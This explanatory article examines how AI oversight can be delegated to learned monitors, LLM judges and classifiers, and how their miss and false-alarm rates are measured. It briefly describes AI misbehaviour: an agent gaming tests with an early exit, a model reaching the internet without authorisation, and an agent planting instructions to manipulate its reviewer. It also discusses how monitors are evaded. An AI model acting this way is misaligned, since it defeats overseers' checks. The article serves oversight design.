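# Which AI oversight tasks can be delegated to learned monitors and evaluators

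## What learned monitors and evaluators do, and how their errors are measured

AI oversight means checking what AI systems do, including whether an answer is right, whether a program acting for someone follows its instructions, and whether a new model is safe enough to release. People used to do most of this work, but developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now hand much of it to other trained models. A learned monitor watches another system's inputs, reasoning, internal activity or actions and flags or blocks some of them. A learned evaluator gives a grade, preference or score to another system's output or behaviour. Both make mistakes, so before relying on one, a developer needs to know which mistakes it makes and how often.

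Learned monitors and evaluators perform three kinds of task. One is output grading, which means judging individual pieces of work. For example, a developer who wants to know which of two summaries of a news article is better gives the evaluator the article and both summaries, and the evaluator picks one.

Anomaly flagging is the search for rare bad cases in a stream of ordinary ones. The stream often comes from an agent, a language model that can run commands, edit files and use other software with little supervision. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent instead inserts a command that ends the program before any test can fail. The monitor has to find that step in the session record and flag it.

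Evaluation scoring assigns a number to a system's behavior, usually over many test runs or sessions, to help people compare systems or decide whether to release one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a model that rated recorded coding sessions for harm from 0 to 10. A 0 meant a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, a 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

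The same model can do all of this with different instructions, but the consequences of an error differ by task. A wrong verdict on one summary among thousands may cancel out in the average, provided the errors are not all in the same direction, whereas correct verdicts elsewhere do not make up for a missed break-in.

### What does the checking

The most flexible evaluator is the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that a developer prompts to assess something. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as

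E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item under assessment, C is the context (typically a prompt that sets out the criteria), and ⊕ joins them into one input. P_LLM is the model's generation of a reply, and E is the resulting evaluation, which can be a score (1 to 5, say, or 0 to 100), a yes or no, a choice between two candidates, or a selection from a longer list. Prompts that compare two candidates may force a winner, allow a tie, or distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the verdict, so a measured error rate applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

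An LLM can also serve as a monitor. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such monitors, gives the model a user's request together with another system's solution or the record of its steps. That record may include the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The monitor reports only whether there was misbehaviour. In a second version of the prompt, it must also quote the passage that supports an accusation, which gives a human reviewer somewhere to start.

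A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, which developers use to train another model. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the other model can learn to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

Safety classifiers sort requests, outputs or actions into allowed and disallowed, often by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold that the developer sets.

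Activation probes use a language model's activations instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model's internal layers produce as it processes its input. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and returns a score. The simplest design multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation and can run on everything the model processes.

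Developers also chain these forms into a cascade, where a check that uses little compute passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (NDTV Profit, 2026) describes a cascade at OpenAI in which probes first screen activity and a reviewer model then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If a case still looks bad, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened.

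### Why people no longer do it all

AI systems produce more text than people can read. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that review millions of conversations in several languages. Agents add to the load because each of their steps may need a check, and more of those steps now have effects outside the conversation. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that tools which act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Reviewing its agents' past activity reportedly costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, according to *When AI agents slip the leash* (The Indian Express, 2026).

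Speed matters as much as volume when an alarm is meant to stop something. Business Today reported in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) that during one training run, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model's unauthorised route to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. A weekly manual audit would have found the same thing only after the run had continued.

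Users who must approve every command an agent runs soon stop reviewing them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Gu and colleagues note that expert graders are expensive and don't always agree with one another. Older automatic measures avoided both problems by counting the words that a translation or summary shared with a reference text, but they fail when a good answer can take many forms.

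Even when monitoring is delegated, someone usually has to review what the monitor flags. In computer security, where this arrangement is decades old, Srikumar and Nguyen describe analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. A monitor's usefulness therefore depends a good deal on how many false alarms it raises.

### Counting the errors

Counting errors requires first labeling each case as harmful or harmless. These labels, called the ground truth, usually come from experts or later outcomes. Each case then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the monitor flagged it.

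| | The case is harmful | The case is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor flags it** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **The monitor lets it pass** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Two rates describe the monitor itself:

- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share of harmful cases that it does not flag
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that it flags

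Recall is one minus the miss rate. The miss rate and the false-positive rate each use only one column of the table. Doubling the number of harmless cases would therefore leave the miss rate unchanged, and the false-positive rate does not measure how many harmful cases were missed.

Most monitors compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent work, so the miss rate falls as the false-positive rate rises. Yang and colleagues compared 22 language models as monitors and found this trade-off in most of them. At the extreme, a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 100%. A miss rate is therefore nearly meaningless unless the false-positive rate is reported with it.

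The person who receives the alarms needs a different figure. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful, TP / (TP + FP), and it runs along the top row of the table. It depends on the monitor and also on the base rate, the share of all cases that are in fact harmful. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate,

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

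### When harm is rare

If 10 of 10 million agent sessions are harmful, a monitor with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate will flag, on average, 9.9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore roughly 0.1%. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flagged session will need more than 800 hours to find about ten harmful ones.

Nothing is wrong with this monitor by ordinary standards. The trouble comes from the base rate of one in a million, as the same monitor shows when the base rate changes:

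| Base rate | Precision | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,010 |

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such odds by intuition, which is why statisticians speak of the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought the point to computer security. He imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. If ten records make one event, that is two bad events in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. (Axelsson's name for precision is the "Bayesian detection rate".)

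In his figures, precision depends much more on the false-positive rate than on recall. Reducing recall from 100% to 70% at that false-positive rate lowers precision only from 66% to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers precision to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allowed.

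Axelsson worried most about how the security officer would respond to false alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its signals are false. He expected a security officer to learn to ignore a detector with a high share of false alarms, even when there were few enough alarms to investigate. He had no experiments from intrusion detection to confirm this. If he was right, low precision raises the combined miss rate of the monitor and the officer, because the officer ignores real intrusions that the monitor flags.

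A cascade, in which a second check reviews the alarms raised by the first, can raise precision. Suppose the second check keeps all ten true alarms in the example above and only 1 in 100 of the false ones. About 100 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 0.1% to 9%. This calculation holds only if the second check doesn't tend to wrongly flag the same harmless cases as the first.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is not useful here, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.9999% of the 10 million sessions.

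A false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. A session may contain 100 actions, so a rate of 0.1% per action can mean a much higher rate per session, even though it sounds like the rate in the example. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session of that length is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

### Agreement between raters

Much output grading, such as judging which of two summaries is better, has no later outcome that can serve as ground truth. Researchers instead report how often the evaluator agrees with people and how often people agree with each other.

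Raw agreement overstates how reliable raters are when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each sort 100 items into safe and unsafe, each calls 90 of them safe, and they agree on 90 items. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would on average both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and so would agree on 82% by chance.

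Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the example, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and negative values mean less. The raters agree that 85 items are safe, but kappa is modest because they agree on only 5 of the 15 items that at least one of them called unsafe, which are the items that matter for oversight.

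Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each rater had called half the items safe, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. Statisticians still disagree about how to interpret kappa, and any fixed threshold for a "good" value deserves some suspicion. Two raters who make the same mistakes can reach a kappa of 1, so high agreement doesn't show that their ratings are correct.

### Rates belong to a set of cases

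A monitor's error rate is measured on cases that someone chose for the test. Exactly half of the 3,010 cases in AutoMonitor-Bench are misbehaviour, because Yang and colleagues paired each bad response with a harmless one to the same request. This is a sensible way to measure the rates of missed misbehaviour and false alarms, but it doesn't directly measure precision in use, where misbehaviour may be thousands of times rarer. AutoMonitor-Bench also includes only clear pairs, and in the category where models exploit loopholes in a task, two experts had to agree on the label. This filtering removes arguable cases, which a monitor would still encounter in real traffic.

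Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate, but they change with the kind of case. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a rule that flags an agent once suspicion has accumulated contributed eight correct detections and one false positive on one part of the data, but two correct detections and five false positives on another. The counts are small, but the same rule had a precision of 89% on the first part and 29% on the second.

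Monitors usually detect new kinds of misbehaviour less reliably than familiar ones. Axelsson cited a large American test of intrusion detectors in which detection rates fell sharply on new types of attack. The false-positive rate held steady, but he suspected this was only because the testers had varied the attacks and not the harmless background traffic. When Yang and colleagues trained a small language model on 153,581 examples of known misbehaviour, its detection likewise improved mostly for behaviour that resembled the examples.

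Test sets can also overstate a monitor's error rate, so two sound measurements of the same system can differ widely. Anthropic reports that the classifier that vets its coding agent's commands had a 7% miss rate on test attacks, but warns against reading this as the rate on real traffic, because testers built the attacks to find where the classifier fails.

Measurements on live traffic would settle how often a monitor errs, but they are hard to make. False positives are visible because someone reviews the alarms, but misses go unnoticed unless someone also examines cases the monitor let pass. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI takes a random 5% of what its probes clear and sends it for further review. Such sampling works well for common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 10 of 10 million sessions are harmful and the monitor misses half of them, a 5% sample of the unflagged sessions would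 contain, on average, 0.25 missed cases.

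## Eight criteria for handing an oversight task to a learned system

Whether a monitor's miss rate and false-positive rate are good enough depends on the task. Researchers in economics, engineering and AI have each listed the features of a task that matter when a machine takes it over from a person, and three of their lists include many of the criteria needed for oversight tasks.

### The 2017 rubric

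Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, asked which tasks suit machine learning in general. Brynjolfsson is an economist and Mitchell a computer scientist, and they published their answer in *Science* as eight conditions:

1. The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, as in labelling medical records by the likelihood of cancer.
2. Large digital data sets of such input-output pairs exist, or people can create them.
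3. The task gives clear feedback, with goals and metrics that people can define clearly.
4. It needs no long chains of reasoning that draw on varied background knowledge or common sense.
5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the system reached its decision.
6. People can tolerate some errors and don't need a provably correct or optimal solution.
7. The thing that the system learns does not change quickly.
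8. The task needs no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

The criteria were written for systems that learn from examples paired with correct answers, and some are now dated. The most dated is the one against long reasoning, because language models now reason at length before they answer and can follow an agent's session over many steps. The requirement for large data sets is weaker, since a developer can set up an LLM judge with a prompt and no training examples, although measuring the judge's errors still takes labelled cases. A language model can also write out reasons for its verdict, though these may not reflect how it reached the verdict. The criterion about physical skill is irrelevant to reading logs.

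The criteria of clear feedback, tolerance for error and slow change still limit which oversight tasks can be delegated, and better reasoning does little to relax them. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell note that a system trained to copy people's decisions can also copy their mistakes. They contrast this with skin cancer diagnosis, where programs that learn from later biopsy results can diagnose images more accurately than doctors. Most oversight tasks have no comparable test that later shows whether a judgment was right. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also note that nearly all learned systems work statistically, so developers can rarely train one to 100% accuracy.

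Whether a learned system can keep up with a changing phenomenon depends on how fast the phenomenon changes compared with how fast new examples arrive. Spam filters keep up with spammers partly because so much new email comes in. A monitor for rare sabotage by AI agents would receive few new examples, so even slow change could make it outdated.

A year later, *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) applied a longer version of the rubric to 964 occupations. Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, and few if any consisted entirely of them. Oversight is probably similar, which is a reason to assess narrow tasks, such as flagging commands that delete data, before oversight as a whole. The paper also stressed that the rubric covers only technical feasibility, not organisational or legal factors.

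### Dividing the work between people and machines

Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms use the term "function allocation" for the division of work between people and machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different level, from full manual control, to suggestions that a person must approve, to a machine that acts without approval.

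For a coding agent, the four functions might be recording the session, scoring how suspicious it is, deciding whether the score warrants a response, and stopping the agent. A developer could fully automate the recording and scoring and still leave a person to stop the agent.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by how it affects the mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss of the people who remain. Their model treats reliability and the consequences of errors as secondary criteria. This order seems wrong for oversight when a single miss can be catastrophic, but the effects on people are easy to forget. If a monitor handles every ordinary case, its human reviewer sees only the strange ones and has less practice at judging them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that machines tend to take over the most measurable tasks, which makes the remaining workers' performance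 harder to evaluate.

### What "Intelligent AI Delegation" adds

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, consider work that people or AI agents hand to one another. All three are at Google DeepMind. They list eleven characteristics of a task: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Three of these matter especially for oversight:

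- Criticality is the importance of the task and the severity of the consequences if it fails or goes badly.
- Verifiability is the relative difficulty and cost of validating the outcome. Mathematical proofs are highly verifiable. Open-ended research is not, so it requires either a highly trusted delegate or expensive, labour-intensive oversight.
- Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects. A draft email is reversible, whereas an email to an outside recipient or the deletion of a database is not.

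Tomašev and colleagues support the framework with research on organisations and with security practice, not with experiments. They write about delegated work in general, and oversight adds a complication because the delegated work is itself a check. One of their examples of a reversible act is flagging a database entry. A monitor that only flags things may still be unsafe to deploy, because a deletion it fails to flag may be permanent.

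### The eight criteria

The criteria below combine these three lists with the measurement problems that rare harm and missing labels create. Nobody has validated them as a set. The 2017 rubric barely covers the questions about optimisation and independent errors, and it mentions adversaries only in its remark on spam. Unlike a tumour, which does not adapt to the classifier that looks for it, a person who wants to misuse a model may well adapt to its safety classifier.

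| Criterion | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Defined target | Would competent people agree on which cases to flag or how to score them? |
| Visible evidence | Does the system receive the information that separates good cases from bad ones? |
| Labels and feedback | Can anyone find out, soon enough to act on it, whether its verdicts were right? |
| Tractable checking | Can the system reach a reliable verdict without having to do something as hard as the original work? |
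| Tolerable errors | What do a false alarm and a miss cost, and are the error rates low enough for those costs? |
| Stability | Will the cases in use keep resembling the cases in the test? |
| No optimisation against the check | Does any person or training process select for whatever gets past the check? |
| Independent errors | Does the system fail on different cases from the model it checks and from the other checks? |

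### Defined target and visible evidence

Many oversight targets are less clear than they sound. "Flag any command that deletes files outside the project folder" has a definite answer in nearly every case, but "flag misaligned behaviour" does not. A learned system returns a verdict for both, so a developer who sees a score may not notice that the second instruction never defined what counts as misaligned. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people can disagree about subjective tasks even when they share a precise rubric.

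The easiest evidence to collect is agreement between experts, which the developer can measure before anyone builds the monitor. Several experts independently label the same cases using the written instruction, and the developer computes their chance-corrected agreement. Low agreement means the instruction needs work or the task is partly a matter of preference. Even when agreement is high, the experts may share a mistake, such as rewarding confident answers over correct ones.

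A monitor may lack the information it needs to assess even a well-defined target. For example, a monitor that reads only an agent's commands cannot tell whether the user authorised a deletion earlier in the conversation. More generally, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell noted that learned systems miss regularities involving variables they cannot observe. Giving the monitor the agent's chain of thought helps only if that text reflects what the model is doing, and Tomašev and colleagues caution that it does not always match the model's internal state. More context also exposes more private data to the monitor.

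To test whether a monitor's input contains the evidence it needs, a developer can give experts exactly the same input and check whether they label it correctly. If they fail but succeed with the full record, missing information is the likely cause, and a more capable model won't necessarily solve the problem. This test does not work for activation probes because people cannot read activations directly, so the developer has to compare the probe's errors with those of monitors that receive other inputs.

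### Labels and feedback

In oversight, it is hard to get labels and the ongoing feedback needed to detect when a monitor's errors are increasing. Some harms surface months later or never, and when a monitor blocks an action, no one can observe whether that action would have caused harm.

A check that works can make the problem worse. Suppose a model writes code, a reviewer catches most of its errors, and the developer records only the quality of what ships. Good results could mean that the model is good or that the reviewer is busy. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and gives a simple way to calculate it. Let σ_raw be the share of outputs that are correct before review, and c the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. The share that is correct after review is then

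σ_corr = σ_raw + (1 − σ_raw) × c

In his worked example, the model is right 66.7% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the delivered work is correct. Someone who judged the model by the delivered work would overestimate its accuracy by 35% (0.90 / 0.667 = 1.35), and might remove the reviewer because of results that depended on the reviewer's corrections.

The formula also shows how masking delays a warning. If the catch rate c stays fixed, σ_corr changes by only (1 − c) times the change in σ_raw. With a catch rate of 70%, a model that gets worse by ten percentage points lowers delivered quality by three percentage points, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

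Azevedo proposes logging outcomes both before and after correction wherever one system hands work to another, and basing the model's authority on the uncorrected record. This is difficult because someone has to establish how good the uncorrected output would have been. He suggests keeping a sample from before the correction or running a separate evaluation channel alongside. His simulations assume, as the theory does, that the catch rate is fixed and that models do not adapt to the reviewer, so they do not show how large masking is in practice. The arithmetic holds regardless, and the advice to keep both records is sound without the rest of the theory.

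Evidence for a learned monitor should therefore come from a stream of independently labelled cases, including cases the monitor cleared and, where it is safe, cases it would have blocked. The delay between verdict and label also matters, because labels that arrive after a year are of little use for a monitor whose traffic changes every month.

### Tractable checking

Much of the case for learned oversight rests on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, which takes many trials to solve but little effort to check. The conjecture that P ≠ NP is a formal version of this idea. If it is true, then for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly.

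A formal proof is the clearest case, because a program can check it line by line without the insight needed to write it. A software test is similar, since it runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from two others. One is factual, as when someone recognises a name on a list but could not have recalled it. The other is aesthetic, as when a model rates a stronger model's writing above its own but cannot write that well. The aesthetic gap is the least useful for oversight, because no objective measurement can confirm that the rating is right.

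Measurements on language models partly support the intuition. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, step by step, and compared their verdicts with human annotators'. The share of steps the models judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would make the two shares equal, so the higher share means only that the models rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

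The gap also varies with the kind of problem, and checking has little advantage when the checker has to redo the work. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' correct rejections helped more when they could compare two DNA strands position by position than in harder scientific tasks. On a task involving reading frames, the ways of dividing a genetic sequence into three-letter units, the models almost never produced a valid answer, yet several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. On networks of electrical resistors, they made systematic checking errors even after extended working because they failed to reconstruct the network.

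Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that this can happen when a question has many right answers, because a producer needs only one and can choose an easy one, while a checker must handle any answer it is given, including borderline cases. For example, one can produce two networks with different structures by drawing them with different numbers of links, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure is much harder. Oversight often puts the checker in this position, and an agent or attacker may choose a case because it is hard to judge.

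How hard a product is to check depends on the property being checked as well as on the product. Wei observes that a website may take a team of engineers years to build, while anyone can quickly see whether it works. But clicking through the pages does not establish that the site has no security holes. A few successful trials can show that something works, but ruling out hidden faults requires ruling out every way it could fail.

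A strategy or research plan is hard to check for several of these reasons at once. There is no complete list of conditions it must satisfy, it may fail because of events nobody has considered, and its results may take years to arrive. Whether it is worth pursuing is a separate judgment. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) proves, within a formal model of mathematics, that even a perfect proof checker gives no information about which valid statements are valuable. With the checker in place, the generator's errors are trivial statements instead of false ones.

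Developers can make some tasks easier to check. The alignment researcher Jan Leike notes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that confirming a bug that a language model has pointed out is much easier than finding it in a large code base. This doesn't help with bugs the model fails to point out. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until each piece can be verified with an available method, such as a unit test. They recognise that this has limits in security, where harmful intent may appear only when someone combines harmless-looking pieces.

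To find out whether checking is tractable, a developer can plant increasingly hard-to-find errors in otherwise good work and record where the checker stops finding them. A checker that finds easy errors may still miss subtle ones. The planted errors must also include the kind that would do the most damage.

### Tolerable errors

How sure should a monitor be before it raises an alarm? Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, given everything the monitor has seen. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm compared with correctly letting a harmless case pass, and C_FN the cost of a miss compared with catching the harmful case. Then

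- flagging the case has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × C_FP
- letting it pass has an expected error cost of p × C_FN

Flagging is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN. Solving for p gives the rule to flag when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a false alarm costs $5 of a reviewer's time. If a miss means that an agent overwrites a scratch file that someone can recreate for $20, the threshold is 5 / 25, or 20%, and the developer accepts four false alarms for each real one at the margin. If a miss instead means that the agent destroys a production database at a cost of $5 million, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and the ratio rises to about a million to one.

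This second result is arithmetically correct but nearly useless as an instruction. At a base rate of one in a million, a session would already sit at the threshold before the monitor had any evidence about it. The monitor could pass a session only if it put the probability of wrongdoing below one in a million. Each alarm would also do more harm if there were so many that reviewers came to ignore them, as Axelsson feared.

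The rule also works only if p is a real probability, and a monitor's suspicion score often isn't one. A developer can check a stated risk of 20% by counting how many of a few hundred labelled cases are harmful, but checking a stated risk of one in a million takes many millions of labelled cases.

When a miss would be catastrophic, a learned monitor should not be the only protection. The developer can also remove the agent's permission to do the damage, or make the damage recoverable. For less extreme harms, the useful evidence is a miss rate for each level of severity, with its uncertainty. A monitor that catches all 300 severe test cases could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, because zero failures in n independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on the failure rate.

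### Stability, optimisation and independent errors

A developer tests a monitor once and then uses it for months, during which users, tasks and the monitored models change. For every form of distribution shift, the basic evidence is the monitor's error rates on cases the developer collected after building it, measured again whenever the monitored model changes. Following Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's point about spam, the developer should also compare how long it takes to collect labels and update the monitor with how long the traffic takes to change.

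Optimisation tends to find the cases a monitor gets wrong, whether it comes from an attacker who can retry a request or a training process that rewards high scores from a reward model. Ordinary change isn't directed at those cases. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and an attacker tries 20 versions of a request. If each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often.

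The delegate can also attack the check directly, which Tomašev and colleagues call verification subversion. In their example, an agent plants instructions in its work to manipulate the AI critic that reviews it. A low error rate on ordinary cases is no evidence that the check can withstand any of these attacks. The relevant test lets skilled people or a training process make a stated number of attempts to defeat the check, and measures how the miss rate rises with the number of attempts.

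Developers often respond to a weak check by adding a second one. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful cases get past both. If they miss the same cases, 10% still get past both, and the second monitor adds only false alarms and expense. This is a particular concern with learned systems because many derive from a few underlying models. Tomašev and colleagues call dependence on a small number of such models cognitive monoculture.

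Average performance can hide the overlap between checks. Azevedo simulated a workflow in which two branches drew on one shared source and fed into a common output. The dependence changed average quality by less than 1%, but quality fell by 29% when the shared source failed. A developer can measure the overlap directly by running all the checks on the same labelled cases and counting how often they fail together.

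### Alternatives, authority and reversibility

A fair objection to any such list is that it is too coarse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations for their suitability for machine learning by averaging crowd workers' ratings of each work activity. Concierges and funeral directors came near the top, at about 3.9 on a five-point scale, and massage therapists came last at 2.78. With this method, several high ratings can outweigh a low one that should rule the machine out. Function allocation has drawn a related complaint. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ frustratingly from what happens in real ones.

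This objection applies to the eight criteria too, though it is less serious if nobody adds them up into a score. A task can meet seven of them and still be unsuitable because it fails the eighth. Applying the criteria also gives no definite result until the developer specifies three more things.

One criterion is how the learned system compares with the available alternative. A monitor that misses 30% of the harmful sessions it reads can still catch more than a careful person who misses 5%. If the monitor reads every session and the person has time for a random 1%, the monitor catches 70% of the harmful sessions and the person about 1%. Azevedo's formula shows a similar effect of review capacity. If a model is right 55% of the time and a reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the work they see, the reviewer must see at least 85% of the work for 80% of what is delivered to be correct. Where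 people cannot read that much, the choice is often between a mediocre learned check and almost no check. In other cases, a simple rule or removing a permission would work better than either.

Another criterion is how much authority the monitor has. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of harmless commands. If a flag only adds a line to a log, these errors do little harm. If a flag halts the agent, a harmless session of 100 commands has an 87% chance of at least one needless halt, assuming independent errors. The power to approve a command matters even more than the power to stop one, because when the monitor's approval replaces a person's, nobody reviews the actions it wrongly approves. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine work that is low in criticality and easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only for the duration of the task and, where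 appropriate, require a person's approval.

The developer also has to know whether anyone can undo the errors. In the production database example, a miss cost $5 million and the threshold for an alarm was one in a million. If a tested backup reduces the loss to $500, the same formula gives a threshold of about 1%, which a developer can test with an affordable number of labelled cases. The backup makes the task reasonable to delegate without any change to the monitor or the agent.

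## Grading written answers in place of human annotators

Grading a fixed set of written answers is probably the easiest oversight task to delegate. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chatbot answers, a rubric, and human annotators with time to grade a few hundred of them. An LLM judge could grade the rest. The chatbot isn't being trained on the judge's grades, so it can't learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly grades highly. The developer mainly needs to know whether the judge grades about as well as another annotator would.

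Researchers usually judge whether a model can replace human annotators by measuring accuracy or correlation, but they have no agreed threshold for either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer.

### The alternative annotator test

The test needs at least three annotators who have graded the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items. It has six steps:

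1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, score how well the LLM's grade matches the remaining annotators' grades, and how well the left-out annotator's grade matches them. With categories such as pass and fail, the score is the share of remaining annotators who gave the same grade.
3. Compute ρ_f, the share of items on which the LLM scores at least as well as the left-out annotator, and ρ_h, the share on which the annotator scores at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
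4. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the annotator's share, because an LLM is cheaper than a person. Then test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests, since each extra test is another chance of a lucky win.
6. Accept the LLM if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The fourth step uses a t-test. With d̄ for the difference ρ_h − ρ_f, s for the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, and n for the number of items,

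t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

A strongly negative t counts as a win for the LLM.

Suppose experts A, B and C each mark the same 100 answers pass or fail, and so does an LLM judge. On ten answers, the judge disagrees with all three experts. On six others, the judge agrees with B and C but not A. On two more, it agrees with A and C but not B, and it never disagrees with C alone. To compare the judge with A, we check which of them better matches B and C. A does better on ten answers, the judge does better on six, and they tie on 84. The judge therefore does at least as well as A on 90% of answers (ρ_f = 0.90), and A does at least as well as the judge on 94% (ρ_h = 0.94), a difference of d̄ = 0.04. The standard deviation is 0.4, so with ε = 0.2, t = (0.04 − 0.2) / (0.4 / 10) = −4.0, which clearly favors the judge.

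| Expert left out | Expert closer | Judge closer | t at ε = 0.2 | t at ε = 0.15 | t at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | −4.0 | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| B | 10 | 2 | −3.5 | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| C | 10 | 0 | −3.3 | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| Judge's wins after correction | | | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The judge passes easily on the same grades with an allowance of 0.2 but fails with 0.15. Every expert also beats the judge more often than it beats them, so a pass can mean only that the judge isn't much worse than the experts.

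The choice of ε therefore matters. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset once ε exceeded 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, with the largest allowance for experts because experts cost the most. But developers often hire experts because mistakes would be serious, which is a reason for a smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues do list the seriousness of mistakes among the things to consider, and they accept any value that a researcher can justify. A developer should choose the value before seeing the results.

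The paper recommends comparing judges by the average of ρ_f over all annotators. Every tie counts in the judge's favour, so this average can also be misleadingly high. In the example, it is 0.90 even though the judge loses to all three experts.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With instructions but no worked examples, none passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations, or on SummEval, where experts rate summaries of news articles. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

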